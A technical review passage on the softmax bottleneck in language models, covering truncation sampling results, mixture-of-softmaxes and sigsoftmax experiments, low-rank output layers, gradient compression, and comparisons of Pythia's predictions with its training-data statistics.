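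The results by model size also don't support the bottleneck explanation. All four models have the same vocabulary, and the hidden size doubles from Small to XL. If BAT sampling mainly repaired bottleneck errors, we would expect it to help the smallest model most and the largest least. The differences in the table show no such trend, and at ordinary settings the larger models were the ones that benefited. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the scores are noisy and the decoder used a similar number of constraints at each size.

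Matching decoding rules by the share of human tokens they reject doesn't make the comparison fully fair, because the rules can still discard different amounts of the model's probability. At strict settings, where text easily becomes monotonous, a rule that discards less could score better on MAUVE for that reason alone.

No one seems to have replicated the pilot or tested BAT sampling on a model larger than GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Later work has used token geometry in decoding for other purposes. In *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models*, Gholami Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2026) introduced Top-W, a rule that scores each token by its probability and its distance from the tokens already kept. They report that it gave the best results in 13 of 15 combinations of model and temperature on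 school mathematics, and in 8 of 15 on a conversation benchmark.

Top-W measures distance between input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network, and does not use the condition Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*. It also favours tokens close to those already kept, so it would tend to keep "Sw" because it resembles "Swift", whereas BAT sampling rejects "Sw" for roughly the same reason. *Decoding in Geometry* (2026) instead presents a rule meant to reduce the crowding of probability among similar tokens in reasoning tasks. If rules that treat similar tokens so differently can all improve results, an improvement from using geometry does not identify one particular cause of error.

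### Truncation in newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019. If newer models no longer need truncation, any tail errors their last layers cause do little harm in ordinary use.

La Rosa tested this in September 2026 on 13 open assistant models with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions with ten options. The models answered each question three times per setting, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Ten of the models also ran with the truncation methods top-p, top-k, min-p and top-nσ. Top-nσ keeps all tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit.

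Without truncation, seven models lost at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on either test between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3. The other six lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro. The study also tested six of the first seven models with truncation, and none of the four rules reliably improved their results at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, with an upper confidence limit of 9 points. With so few questions, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

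Truncation helped where accuracy had collapsed. All four rules improved every collapsing model on which La Rosa tried them at 1.3, and the best rule for each model and task came within six points of the accuracy at 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest fall on MMLU-Pro, and these are its scores there, averaged over several levels of numerical precision:

| Rule | Temperature 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
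| No truncation | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 51.2% | 43.3% | 26.8% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |

At temperature 1.0, Llama-3.1-8B had already lost accuracy, and truncation helped. The rules in the table act after temperature scaling. Applying top-p before temperature scaling raised the score at temperature 1.3 from 16.0% to 37.5%, because the rule then acts on a sharper distribution and removes more of the tail.

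The collapsing models mostly failed to finish their responses rather than giving more wrong answers. A typical failed response began sensibly, then turned into a string of unrelated words that continued until it hit the length limit. On the few MMLU-Pro questions where Llama-3.1-8B completed its response at 1.3, it was as accurate as when it always picked the most likely token. This is what one would expect if a few badly chosen tokens make the text incoherent while the model's reasoning is otherwise intact.

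### What the collapse implies about the last layer

A higher temperature can produce this pattern without any rank limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that each step has one near-certain token and 200,000 unsuitable ones, each with a probability of one in a billion at temperature 1. The unsuitable tokens then have a combined probability of 0.02%, and a text of 200 such steps avoids them all 96% of the time. At temperature 1.3, their combined probability rises to 2.3%, and the text avoids them all only about 1% of the time.

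If later training had widened the gap between the top logit and the others by 3, the unsuitable tokens would have only 0.24% of the probability at temperature 1.3, and 62% of texts would contain none of them. A full-rank layer would behave identically.

Changing the temperature also has the same effect as rescaling the hidden state h, since dividing every logit by 1.3 gives the same probabilities as dividing h by 1.3. Two models with the same output matrix can therefore start producing worse text at different temperatures just because one computes longer hidden states, even though their last layers can express the same set of distributions.

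La Rosa's comparison of two assistants built on the same base model supports this. Hermes-3-8B lost half as many points on MMLU-Pro as Llama-3.1-8B, and the share of its responses that hit the length limit rose by 38 points, compared with 75 for Llama. The two models have the same hidden size and the same rank limit, so the rank limit cannot explain the difference. However, later training may have changed the output vectors as well as the hidden states, and the bottleneck could still contribute to both models' results.

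Differences between model families also do not match the size of the bottleneck. Qwen3-1.7B has about 74 vocabulary tokens per hidden dimension and Llama-3.1-8B has about 31, so Qwen has the tighter bottleneck. Yet Qwen lost less than one point on MMLU-Pro between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3. This shows that other factors can outweigh the bottleneck, but it does not measure the bottleneck's effect, because the two models also differ in training data and much else. La Rosa does not identify a cause for the differences between models.

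Truncation did not help at default temperatures, which is evidence against large, harmful tail errors in the models that kept their accuracy. The result at 1.0 is more informative because a temperature of 0.7 already suppresses most of the tail. Neither result is evidence against errors among the likely tokens, since truncation leaves those errors in place.

### Open-ended writing

Tests with one checkable answer are poorly suited to detecting bottleneck errors. A solution to a mathematics problem contains many steps with one near-certain continuation, where the last layer should produce little error. Only the final answer is graded, so an odd word in the middle doesn't affect the score unless it leads to a wrong final answer. La Rosa did not test stories or essays, which have more contexts where many words are plausible.

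Ding and colleagues compared seven sampling methods, including their own truncation rule, min-k, which sorts tokens by logit and discards those below the steepest drop near the top. Llama-3-8B produced creative writing with each method, and another language model judged it against text that Llama-3-8B produced by always picking the most likely token. At temperature 1.0, the seven methods won between 48% and 59% of comparisons, with min-k the highest. At temperature 3.0, top-p won none, while min-p won 52%.

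On GSM8K at temperature 1.0, the five truncation rules scored within about two points of one another, so the choice of rule may matter more for writing than for mathematics. But human judges who compared min-k with top-nσ on 200 pairs of texts showed no significant preference. The creative-writing comparison also omitted plain sampling at temperature 1.0, so it cannot show whether truncation improves creative writing at that temperature. Attributing a benefit to the last layer would also require comparing models that differ in that layer and little else.

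## Training experiments that vary the last layer

Several research groups have trained models that differ almost only in the last layer. Some raised the rank of the log-probabilities above the limit of d + 1, and others lowered the rank. The loss mostly changed in the direction the rank theorem suggests. But the last layer also determines which corrections reach the rest of the network during training, so a change in loss can come from what a model can express or from how well it learns.

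### Averaging several softmaxes

Yang and colleagues designed the mixture of softmaxes to escape the rank limit. The network computes K hidden states for each context and K weights πₖ that add up to 1, and the layer takes a weighted average of the K softmax distributions:

p̂ᵢ = Σₖ πₖ · exp(wᵢ · hₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · hₖ)

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials does not simplify as the logarithm of a single exponential does, so the log-probabilities are no longer weighted sums of the columns of W, and their table can have any rank up to V. The averaging has to come after the softmax because an average of hidden states is another hidden state, so a layer that averages first keeps the original rank limit.

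In the three-token toy model, the best fit to the true distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) with one hidden state was (0.33, 0.50, 0.17). With two hidden states, 100 and −100, the first softmax puts nearly all its probability on token 2 and the second on token 3. Mixing them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 matches the true distribution to within one part in a million, so token 1, which is impossible, gets almost no probability.

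Yang and colleagues tested the mixture on recurrent networks, the usual architecture for language models in 2017. The table compares test perplexities for models with similar numbers of parameters.

| Text collection | Ordinary softmax | Mixture of softmaxes | Drop in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 51.1 | 47.69 | 0.07 |
| WikiText-2 | 44.3 | 40.68 | 0.09 |
| 1B Word | 42.77 | 37.10 | 0.14 |

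The first two rows use dynamic evaluation, which keeps adjusting the model's weights to the test text as the model processes it. Without dynamic evaluation, the mixture lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 on Penn Treebank and from 65.8 to 61.5 on WikiText-2. The gain was largest on 1B Word, which is so large that overfitting is unlikely. The mixture also fitted its training text better, with a perplexity of 36.4 compared with 41.5 for the baseline, so its advantage did not come from better generalisation.

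### Whether rank produced the gain

As a control, Yang and colleagues built a layer with the same number of parameters as the mixture, but which averages the hidden states before the softmax. On WikiText-2 it did slightly worse than the ordinary softmax, which suggests that the extra structure alone does not help. On Penn Treebank, however, it achieved nearly half of the mixture's gain without raising the rank limit.

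Mixtures of 7 or 10 softmaxes did not improve models that predict single characters, which have no bottleneck. This is expected if mixtures help by removing the bottleneck.

A third test varied the number of softmaxes on Penn Treebank:

| Softmaxes | Estimated rank (maximum 10,000) | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
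| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

Perplexity is only loosely correlated with rank in these results, although Yang and colleagues regard the correlation as strong support for their theory. An ordinary softmax with a rank of 400 reached a perplexity of 58.95, and using three softmaxes raised the rank 16-fold with almost no improvement in perplexity. Going from 10 to 15 softmaxes then added only 8 to the rank but lowered perplexity by 0.36. The first comparison is not entirely fair, because the mixtures had output vectors of 280 numbers and the ordinary model had 400. Still, each added softmax gives the network another hidden state for fitting a context, and the higher rank may be a by-product of that.

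### Raising the rank without extra hidden states

Kanai and colleagues raised the rank of the log-probability matrix without adding parameters by replacing softmax with sigsoftmax. Sigsoftmax multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid before dividing by the sum, so exp(z) becomes exp(z)/(1 + exp(−z)). The logarithm of this expression is 2z − log(1 + exp(z)), which is not linear in the logit z. In networks with a hidden size of 400, sigsoftmax raised the rank on Penn Treebank from 402 to 4,640 and achieved lower perplexities than softmax on both Penn Treebank and WikiText-2.

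Rank did not predict perplexity well in these experiments. A function that used only the sigmoid gave a rank of 1,304 on Penn Treebank and did slightly better than sigsoftmax, with a perplexity of 48.9 against 49.2. Another function, which set all negative logits to zero, gave a rank of 8,243, but its perplexity was above 100,000. Kanai and colleagues attribute the high perplexity to unstable gradients.

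Sigsoftmax would not let the toy model make its impossible token, token 1, the least likely either. The function always increases with the logit, so it keeps the tokens in the same order as their logits.

A high rank means that the model's log-probabilities, taken over many contexts, do not fit into a few dimensions. The layer can have a high rank without having more numbers to adjust in any single context, and with sigsoftmax it still has only d. Similarly, a curve can wind through many dimensions even though one number is enough to locate a point on it.

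*Mixtape* (2019), by Yang, Luong and colleagues, was an attempt to get the benefits of the mixture with less computation. The method averages logits and then applies a single softmax. It avoids the rank limit because the averaging weights differ from token to token.

### Why the ordinary softmax remained standard

The main obstacle to using a mixture of softmaxes is that it slows training. In most of Yang and colleagues' settings, training took two to three times as long. On WikiText-2 with a single GPU, it took 6.4 times as long, because the mixture needed so much memory that they had to split each batch.

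Vocabularies have grown since then. With 15 softmaxes, Qwen3.5-4B would compute 3.7 million logits for every token instead of 248,320. Its output matrix is about a sixth of the model, so 14 more passes through it would roughly triple the total computation.

The known gains in transformers, the architecture of current models, are also modest. In Chang and McCallum's experiments with GPT-2, the plain mixture closed about 7% of the gap between the Small and Medium versions, half as much as their multi-facet softmax. A developer could probably get the same gain by making the network slightly larger.

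Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026), in *MultiHashFormer*, built a layer with a higher rank limit, but their aim was to stop the parameter count from growing with the vocabulary. Each token gets a code of three or four numbers, and the network predicts these numbers one after another, using a new hidden state for each. A token's log-probability is the sum of the scores for its code numbers, minus a constant shared by all tokens. With three-number codes, the rank can therefore reach 3d + 1.

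Among models with a billion parameters, the higher-rank model averaged 50.8 on ten language tests, compared with 49.2 for a lower-rank model with the same parameter count. Among models with 100 million parameters, the averages were nearly the same, at 40.6 and 40.5. If the higher rank caused the improvement, the smaller models should have gained more, because their hidden states are less than half as long. But the comparison is a weak test of rank because Xue and colleagues also changed how tokens enter the network.

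### Lowering the rank

To lower the rank of W to r, researchers replace it with the product of a V-by-r matrix and an r-by-d matrix. The hidden state still has d entries, but the logits depend on only r linear combinations of them.

Godey and colleagues froze Pythia models and Llama-7B, then trained new output layers of different ranks on them, using about 150 million tokens for each layer. Performance began to drop noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the network's size. However, the frozen networks had originally been trained with full-rank output matrices. A network trained with a low-rank output layer from the start could adapt its hidden states to that layer, so its threshold may be lower.

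Godey and Artzi trained whole models from scratch. Their eight models share the same network, with six layers and a hidden size of 4,096, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They have about 2 billion parameters each and differ only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. These are the results after 11 billion tokens of training:

| Rank | Average accuracy on six tests | Perplexity on LAMBADA (last word of a passage) |
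|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% | 406.6 |
| 64 | 45.2% | 129.7 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 73.2 |
| 256 | 49.1% | 47.9 |
| 512 | 49.2% | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5% | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8% | 37.3 |

The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, 16 times faster. But no developer would use a rank of 32, which leaves 1,536 vocabulary tokens per dimension. The current models listed in the first section have between 18 and 97 tokens per dimension, which with this vocabulary corresponds to ranks between about 500 and 2,700. The differences in the table are much smaller in that range. If the absolute rank matters rather than the ratio, current models fall where the table shows little difference between ranks, since their hidden sizes start at 2,560.

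Doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average test score by 0.26 points, or by 0.55 in the weighted average that Godey and Artzi quote. Only one model was trained at each rank, and after 5 billion tokens the rank-2,048 model was ahead by 0.13 points, so the test scores alone do not establish a difference. The loss on held-out text is better evidence, because it stayed lower for higher ranks throughout training, including for rank 4,096 compared with 2,048.

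The low-rank models also have fewer parameters, with totals ranging from 1.8 billion to 2.0 billion across the runs, but Godey and Artzi consider this difference too small to explain the results. A bigger problem is that a narrow last layer limits both the distributions a model can express and the gradients that pass back through it during training, and which of these limits worsened the results cannot be determined from these runs.

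### A model that can express a language but fails to learn it

Godey and colleagues found that the smaller Pythia models got worse as training went on. Pythia-160M's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its final one. A limit on which distributions a model can express cannot by itself cause this decline, because the limit stays the same throughout training.

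The output matrices changed at around the same time as the decline. Their singular values had gradually become almost equal, and then one suddenly grew far larger than the rest. Godey and colleagues link the decline to the softmax bottleneck. If they are right, the bottleneck must have affected how the models learned, because the architecture could still express every distribution it had produced earlier. The evidence is only that the two changes happened at around the same time in one family of models.

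Godey and Artzi designed an artificial language to separate what a model can learn from what it can express. Each text is a single token, drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated to the end. After the first token, a perfect model would always predict the same token. The circle construction from the earlier sections shows that two hidden dimensions are enough to express these predictions.

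They trained transformers with a hidden size of 576 on about 41 million tokens of this language, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens. With small vocabularies, the models learned the language at most of the learning rates tested. Training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest sizes no tested learning rate worked. In samples drawn at temperature 0.9, a model with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens correctly kept repeating its starting token. With 32,768, some wrong tokens appeared, and with 131,072 most of the output was wrong.

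These failures cannot come from a limit on what the model can express, but the last layer is not their only possible cause. A larger vocabulary also gives the model far fewer separate opportunities to learn each token. All the models saw 640,000 texts of 64 tokens each, which comes to 625 texts per token with the smallest vocabulary and about five with the largest. Godey and Artzi point out that even in the largest vocabulary each token should occur roughly 300 times, but nearly all of those occurrences are repetitions within the same few texts.

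The models that used the same vectors for input and output did not do clearly better than the others, which weighs against this alternative. In those models, a network that passed its input through unchanged could have handled every token without learning each one separately.

### The gradient on its way back through W

Godey and Artzi attribute the failures to the loss of part of the error signal at the last layer. When the model sees a token in training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p̂ − y, where y is 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others. This gradient has V numbers, one for each logit. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer, multiplies it by Wᵀ to get d numbers for the hidden state. The earlier layers are updated using only those d numbers, so any part of p̂ − y that Wᵀ maps to zero has no effect on them.

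In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, this lost part had 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm, or length. The surviving part had 31% to 14%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the two parts are perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, when the lost part has 95% of the length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%.

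A random output matrix would do about as badly as a trained one, preserving roughly √(d/V) of the logit gradient's length, or 18% for Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the loss therefore depends mostly on the matrix's shape, and training does little to reduce it. In principle the loss could be smaller, because fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions could capture about 70% of the logit gradient in Pythia-1B.

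The remaining gradient also differs from the original. In Llama-3.1-70B, it still pushed the observed token's logit in the right direction, but it pushed the logits of the next five to ten tokens much more weakly. Its values for the tail became more scattered, which Godey and Artzi describe as noise.

One example uses GPT-2 and the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When "May" is the observed token, the surviving gradient also raises the logits of "Shall", "Might" and "Mayhem". When "1907" is the observed token, the tokens most affected include neighbouring years and the fragment "metry". Raising the logits of neighbouring years may be useful, since those years are likely in similar sentences. Raising the logit of "Might" after "born on" is a mistake that other training examples would have to correct.

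### From lost norm to slower learning

Losing much of the gradient's norm at the last layer does not prove that training suffers. Backpropagation still computes the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. The lost part corresponds to changes in the logits that no change in the hidden state could produce, so the earlier layers could not use it.

In the extreme case of the toy model at its optimum, the average gradient loses 100% of its norm, although the hidden state is already the best available for that W.

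Much of the gradient norm is also sampling noise. Suppose a model correctly gives "light", "water" and "sound" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in some context. When "water" occurs, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), which has a norm of 1.07. The probabilities are already correct, so the gradients average to zero over many occurrences of the context.

In a more direct test, Godey and Artzi took batches of 1,024 tokens and changed the logits by the same total amount in two ways, either by following the logit gradient itself or by moving the hidden states along their own gradient. Following the logit gradient lowered the loss by orders of magnitude more. But it adjusts every logit in every context separately, which amounts to memorising the batch, and no model could generalise to new text that way. The test does show that hidden size matters. Two Pythia models with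 1 and 1.4 billion parameters but the same hidden size gave almost identical curves, and models with larger hidden sizes did better.

If compression of the gradient slows training, reducing the compression should speed it up. Godey and Artzi tried three remedies in preliminary experiments:

- pushing the columns of W to be perpendicular to one another;
- adding a penalty when the change in the logits points away from the full gradient;
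- replacing Wᵀ in the backward pass with a fixed random matrix, a technique called feedback alignment.

All three remedies slowed training. Godey and Artzi conclude that the problem needs a new kind of output layer. They argue that existing high-rank layers would not solve it, because any function from d numbers to V logits passes back a gradient of at most d numbers. The results would also be expected if the lost gradient norm did little harm, although each remedy has side effects that could hide a benefit.

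Better evidence comes from a model with a second path for the gradient. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) adds a component that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the context and copying the token there. This component's gradient has one entry for each earlier position instead of one for each vocabulary token, so much less of it is lost during backpropagation.

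In a model with 135 million parameters, the copying component lowered the loss from 2.794 to 2.763 nats per token. When Godey and Artzi blocked its gradient from reaching the earlier layers, the loss was 2.786, so the component kept only about a quarter of its gain. The blocked model had the same architecture and could express the same distributions, so most of the benefit came from the component's effect on how the earlier layers learned. In models that predict single bytes, with 257 possible outputs and a hidden size of 576, the last layer loses none of the gradient, and the copying component did not lower the loss.

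Both results fit the gradient account, but they have other possible explanations. Blocking the gradient also stops the earlier layers from learning features useful for copying, which would weaken the component even without a bottleneck. The byte models had only about a quarter as much text in each context, so they had less to copy from. Each result comes from a single run.

The component also solved the one-token language with vocabularies of up to 512,000 tokens, where an ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy. This result adds little evidence about the bottleneck, because the language requires only copying, and a model that can copy doesn't need to learn an output vector for each token.

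### Where the probability went

Nearly all of these experiments measure average loss or test accuracy, which don't show which tokens lost probability when a model improved. For example, the mixture of softmaxes lowered the loss on 1B Word by 0.14 nats. The loss would fall by that much if the ordinary model had put 13% of its probability on unsuitable words and the mixture had put none there, but it could also fall by that much if both models gave unsuitable words the same share and the mixture divided the rest more accurately.

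Yang and colleagues list the top predictions for six contexts, chosen because the mixture did better on them than the control that averages hidden states. One context ends with "as the days go by the south", and the next word is "african". The mixture assigns 15% each to "africa" and "african". The control assigns 38% to the end of the sentence, followed by "and", "of" and "or". Here the mixture shifted probability from generic continuations to words that suit the topic.

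Another context is about people sentenced for "sabotage and", where the next word is "conspiracy". The mixture gives 3% to both "conspiracy" and "incest". "Incest" is a poor candidate, but it is in the top five even though the mixture has a rank of nearly 10,000.

The one-token language is the only case here in which every wrong token is certainly impossible. The models with large vocabularies often produced these impossible tokens, even though their last layers could have made them as unlikely as necessary.

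## Comparing models with a known target distribution

To find which tokens get too much probability, researchers need to know the correct probabilities. They can get these for many contexts at once either by inventing a language or by counting which tokens follow each context in a model's training data.

### An artificial language written by GPT-2

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 Medium network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and then used it as the target language. Its sentences look roughly like English ("the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis"), and the exact probability of any sentence is the product of its token probabilities. They sampled a million sentences at temperature 0.85, trained new networks on them, and scored 500,000 fresh sentences with both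 the new networks (p̂) and the original (p*). The error for a sentence x is log p̂(x) − log p*(x), which is negative when the new network underestimates the sentence's probability.

The new networks underestimated the probabilities of most of the fresh sentences. Any imperfect model will do so on average, because its mean error in log probability over sentences drawn from the language is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive. The larger underestimate for rarer sentences is more informative. Rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors can accumulate over more tokens, but the error on long sentences exceeded the average error per token multiplied by the length.

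More training data reduced the error but did not eliminate it. LeBrun and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium on 30 million sentences, 500,000 new ones at a time, and the error on test sentences fell at first and then levelled off. When they trained on a fixed set of a million sentences, the error on those sentences reached about zero after five passes, but the error on other sentences did not.

### Where the missing probability went

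If a model gives some sentences too little probability, it must give other sequences too much. The network did not overestimate the most probable sentences, so LeBrun and colleagues tested it on damaged ones. They changed each test sentence up to 30 times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a random token, which produced 15 million sequences. The network's estimates were about right after a few changes and too high after more. Among sequences with the same true probability, it underestimated the intact ones and overestimated the heavily damaged ones. It also overestimated strings of random tokens.

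These errors are logarithms of ratios, so they do not measure how much probability moved. Overestimating a sequence a millionfold makes no difference if its true probability is e^−200, unless there are an enormous number of such sequences. The underestimates are a better guide to the practical effect. If a model gave every well-formed sentence half its true probability, half of the model's samples would not be well-formed. For a 20-token sentence, losing only 3.4% of the probability at each token is enough to halve the total.

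The rank limit is unlikely to have caused these errors. The original network has a hidden size of 1,024, so its logits have a rank of at most 1,024, and the temperature does not change that. A new GPT-2 Medium has the same hidden size and could represent the language exactly. GPT-2 Large has a hidden size of 1,280, which is more than the language requires. Both still underestimated the probability of test sentences after training on 30 million sentences. GPT-2 Small has a hidden size of 768, yet after training on a million sentences it did only slightly worse than Medium, and the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

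Too little data or training is a more likely cause. Thirty million sentences of at most 128 tokens contain at most 3.8 billion tokens, just over 1% of what the Pythia models trained on. The last layer also compresses the gradient whether or not it can express the target, which could have slowed learning.

LeBrun and colleagues also varied the temperature of the original network between 0.70 and 1.15, and the new networks did worse on the low-temperature languages, which have lower entropy. This result does not show which languages had the larger error per token, so it does not necessarily contradict the idea that contexts with many plausible tokens are the hardest. The comparison matched sentences by probability, and a sentence of a given probability is longer in a low-entropy language, so errors could add up over more positions. Among the published samples, a sentence of about 30 words at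 temperature 0.70 has a log-probability of −62, while one of 13 words at 1.15 has −91.

### Languages that a small network can represent

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) repeated training often enough to separate random errors from systematic ones. They used two artificial languages and trained 100 networks at each of 100 sample sizes. One of the languages has 1,024 tokens, and each token depends only on the previous 16. The network can represent this language exactly.

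Their measure is the collision probability C(p) = Σ pᵢ², the chance that two tokens drawn independently from a distribution are the same. It is high for a concentrated distribution and low for a spread-out one. If b is the difference between the networks' average distribution and the target p, the expected collision probability of a trained network is

C(p) + variance + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

The variance here is the variance of each token's probability across trained networks, summed over tokens. Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.5), half the networks learn (0.6, 0.4) and half learn (0.4, 0.6). The average matches the target, but every network has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Random error therefore makes models look too concentrated. The last term can be negative and outweigh the others. For example, a network that starts out nearly uniform and has not finished learning is too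 spread out.

Skobelev and colleagues found errors in both directions, and more data brought the networks closer to the target. An ideally trained model with a softmax bottleneck has at least as much entropy as its target, but excess entropy is not enough to diagnose a bottleneck. Finite data and incomplete training can give a network without a bottleneck either too much or too little entropy.

In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024), Borenstein, Svete and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on languages generated by simple finite-state machines. The rank of a language's logits strongly predicted how well both kinds of network learned it. But a language of higher rank also has more independent quantities to learn, so it might still be hard to learn even with a wide enough last layer.

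### Pythia against the counts in its training data

Experiments on artificial languages don't show how far models' predictions are from the statistics of real text. Izzo compared the next-token predictions of the Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters) with the empirical next-token distributions in their public training data, the Pile.

Izzo drew contexts of 1 to 64 tokens in roughly equal numbers from bins of length and frequency, which gave 83,963 contexts. A plain random sample would have been useless, because about 99% of it would have been long strings, most of which occur only once. Percentages from Izzo's sample therefore do not describe ordinary text, where most contexts are long and unique.

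In a fifth of the sample, the model matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly, with a total variation distance of at most 0.0056. At the other extreme, many contexts had a distance close to 1. These are the medians for the 2.8-billion-parameter model:

| | Best-fitted tenth | All contexts | Worst-fitted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Occurrences in the data | 22,380 | 3,573 | 2 |
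| Entropy of the observed frequencies (nats) | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of the model's distribution (nats) | 0.0008 | 2.64 | 4.61 |

The best-fitted contexts are mostly templates and standard pieces of code with one possible continuation. One of them, a fragment of markup that ends in "supplementary-", occurs 6.4 million times.

Half of the worst-fitted contexts occur at most twice, like the one ending in "challenges, like" in the first section. In these contexts, Pythia's next-token distribution is typically as spread out as a uniform choice among 100 tokens, and it is probably closer to the true distribution than the observed frequencies are. Much of the gap between Pythia and the observed frequencies is therefore noise in the frequencies, and a better model would not necessarily close it.

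### Testing the low-rank fit

The 2.8-billion-parameter model has a hidden size of 2,560. To test how much of the gap this size could account for, Izzo removed the rest of the network, gave every context its own hidden state of 2,560 freely adjustable numbers, and optimised these together with a free output matrix to minimise the cross-entropy. The resulting distributions were far closer to the observed frequencies than those of any trained Pythia model, including models with wider last layers. If the last layer's rank were the main obstacle, this fit would have failed too. Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis of Yang and colleagues does not hold for this sample.

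One possible objection is that the fit has so many free numbers that success was guaranteed. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the count is as follows:

- The hidden states have 2,560 × 83,963 numbers, or about 215 million.
- The output matrix has 2,560 × 50,000 numbers, or about 130 million.
- The table of probabilities has 83,963 × 50,000 entries, or about 4.2 billion.

The table has about 12 entries for every free parameter, so the fit could not have reproduced an arbitrary table. But this table is far from arbitrary, because most of its entries are zero. Half of the contexts have an entropy of at most 0.24 nats, so their most frequent continuation has a share of at least 79%. For each of these contexts, the fit has 2,560 numbers to describe little more than one effective choice.

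Contexts with only one continuation do not test the rank limit, because two dimensions are enough to fit any number of them, as the circle construction showed. Izzo does not report how many of these the sample contains, but 14,085 contexts, a sixth of the sample, occur fewer than ten times and so have at most nine continuations. The hardest cases for a low-rank layer are probably the 3,761 single-token contexts that each occur more than a million times, because these can have thousands of continuations. Izzo reports the distances only for the whole sample, so a poor fit on this small group could go unnoticed.

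The fit also had an advantage over a real model because it could memorise the noise in rare contexts, which a model that generalises should ignore. Part of its lead over Pythia comes from contexts in which Pythia's prediction is better.

Izzo cautions that the fit covers only about 84,000 contexts, whereas Pythia made roughly 300 billion predictions during training. In defence of the comparison, Izzo notes that the sampled contexts occur a total of about 254 billion times in the data. That total is less reassuring than it looks, because the rank limit depends on how many different distributions the layer has to produce, and each context adds only one, however often it occurs.

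More contexts would not greatly reduce the number of free parameters per table entry, because each new context adds its own hidden state. With n contexts, the ratio is d/V + d/n, which is about 8% here and would approach 5% as n grows. However, the fit could no longer tailor the output matrix to one sample. To test the effect of this directly, one could fit the matrix on half of the contexts, freeze it, and then adjust only the hidden states for the other half.

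Despite these reservations, the experiment is the best evidence that the last layer accounts for little of the distance between Pythia and its training data on this sample. It is much weaker evidence about the tail, because the small errors there that degrade long texts barely change the total variation distance.

### Frequent contexts with many continuations

Noise cannot explain all of the poorly fitted contexts. Among those that occur at least 10,000 times, Izzo compared the entropy of the observed frequencies with the distance between those frequencies and the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions. The rank correlation was +0.81, where 1 means that both measures give the same order. Contexts with many real continuations remained badly fitted however often they occurred.

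In one example, Java code marks a field with "@Expose" and continues on the next line with "private String". The next token begins the field's name, which the programmer chooses. The string occurs 14,151 times, and the model's distance from the observed frequencies is 0.79. If the true distribution were uniform over 311 tokens, which would match the observed entropy of 5.74 nats, sampling error from 14,151 continuations would produce a distance of only about 0.06. The model's distribution has an entropy of 6.91 nats, the same as a uniform distribution over about 1,000 tokens.

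The softmax bottleneck predicts this pattern, because it should do the most damage where many tokens are plausible and should make the model's distribution too spread out. But another of Izzo's results fits the bottleneck poorly. Among frequent contexts with high entropy, the model fitted longer ones better, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. The last layer can produce the same set of distributions whatever the context length, so its limit does not explain why length helps, unless the distributions that follow long contexts are easier to express. Izzo suggests that a longer input may let the transformer compute a larger class of distributions.

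Another possible explanation is how Pythia's training data is split up. The training program cuts the text into windows of 2,049 tokens, so a model predicts what follows a short string without any earlier text only when the string starts a window. For the Java example, this happens about seven times. In the other 14,000 or so cases, the model also has the preceding code, which often helps to determine the name. The model is therefore rarely trained directly on the average over all programs, which is the target in Izzo's comparison. The missing text matters less for longer strings.

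Pythia does generalise from the other occurrences. Its predictions are closer to the frequencies in the whole corpus than to those at the start of windows. Still, short contexts contribute little to the total loss, and Izzo thinks training gives them low priority for this reason.

The 12-billion-parameter model's developers specified its starting weights incorrectly, so Izzo is cautious about comparing it with smaller models. However, the general differences between well and badly fitted contexts are the same at every size.

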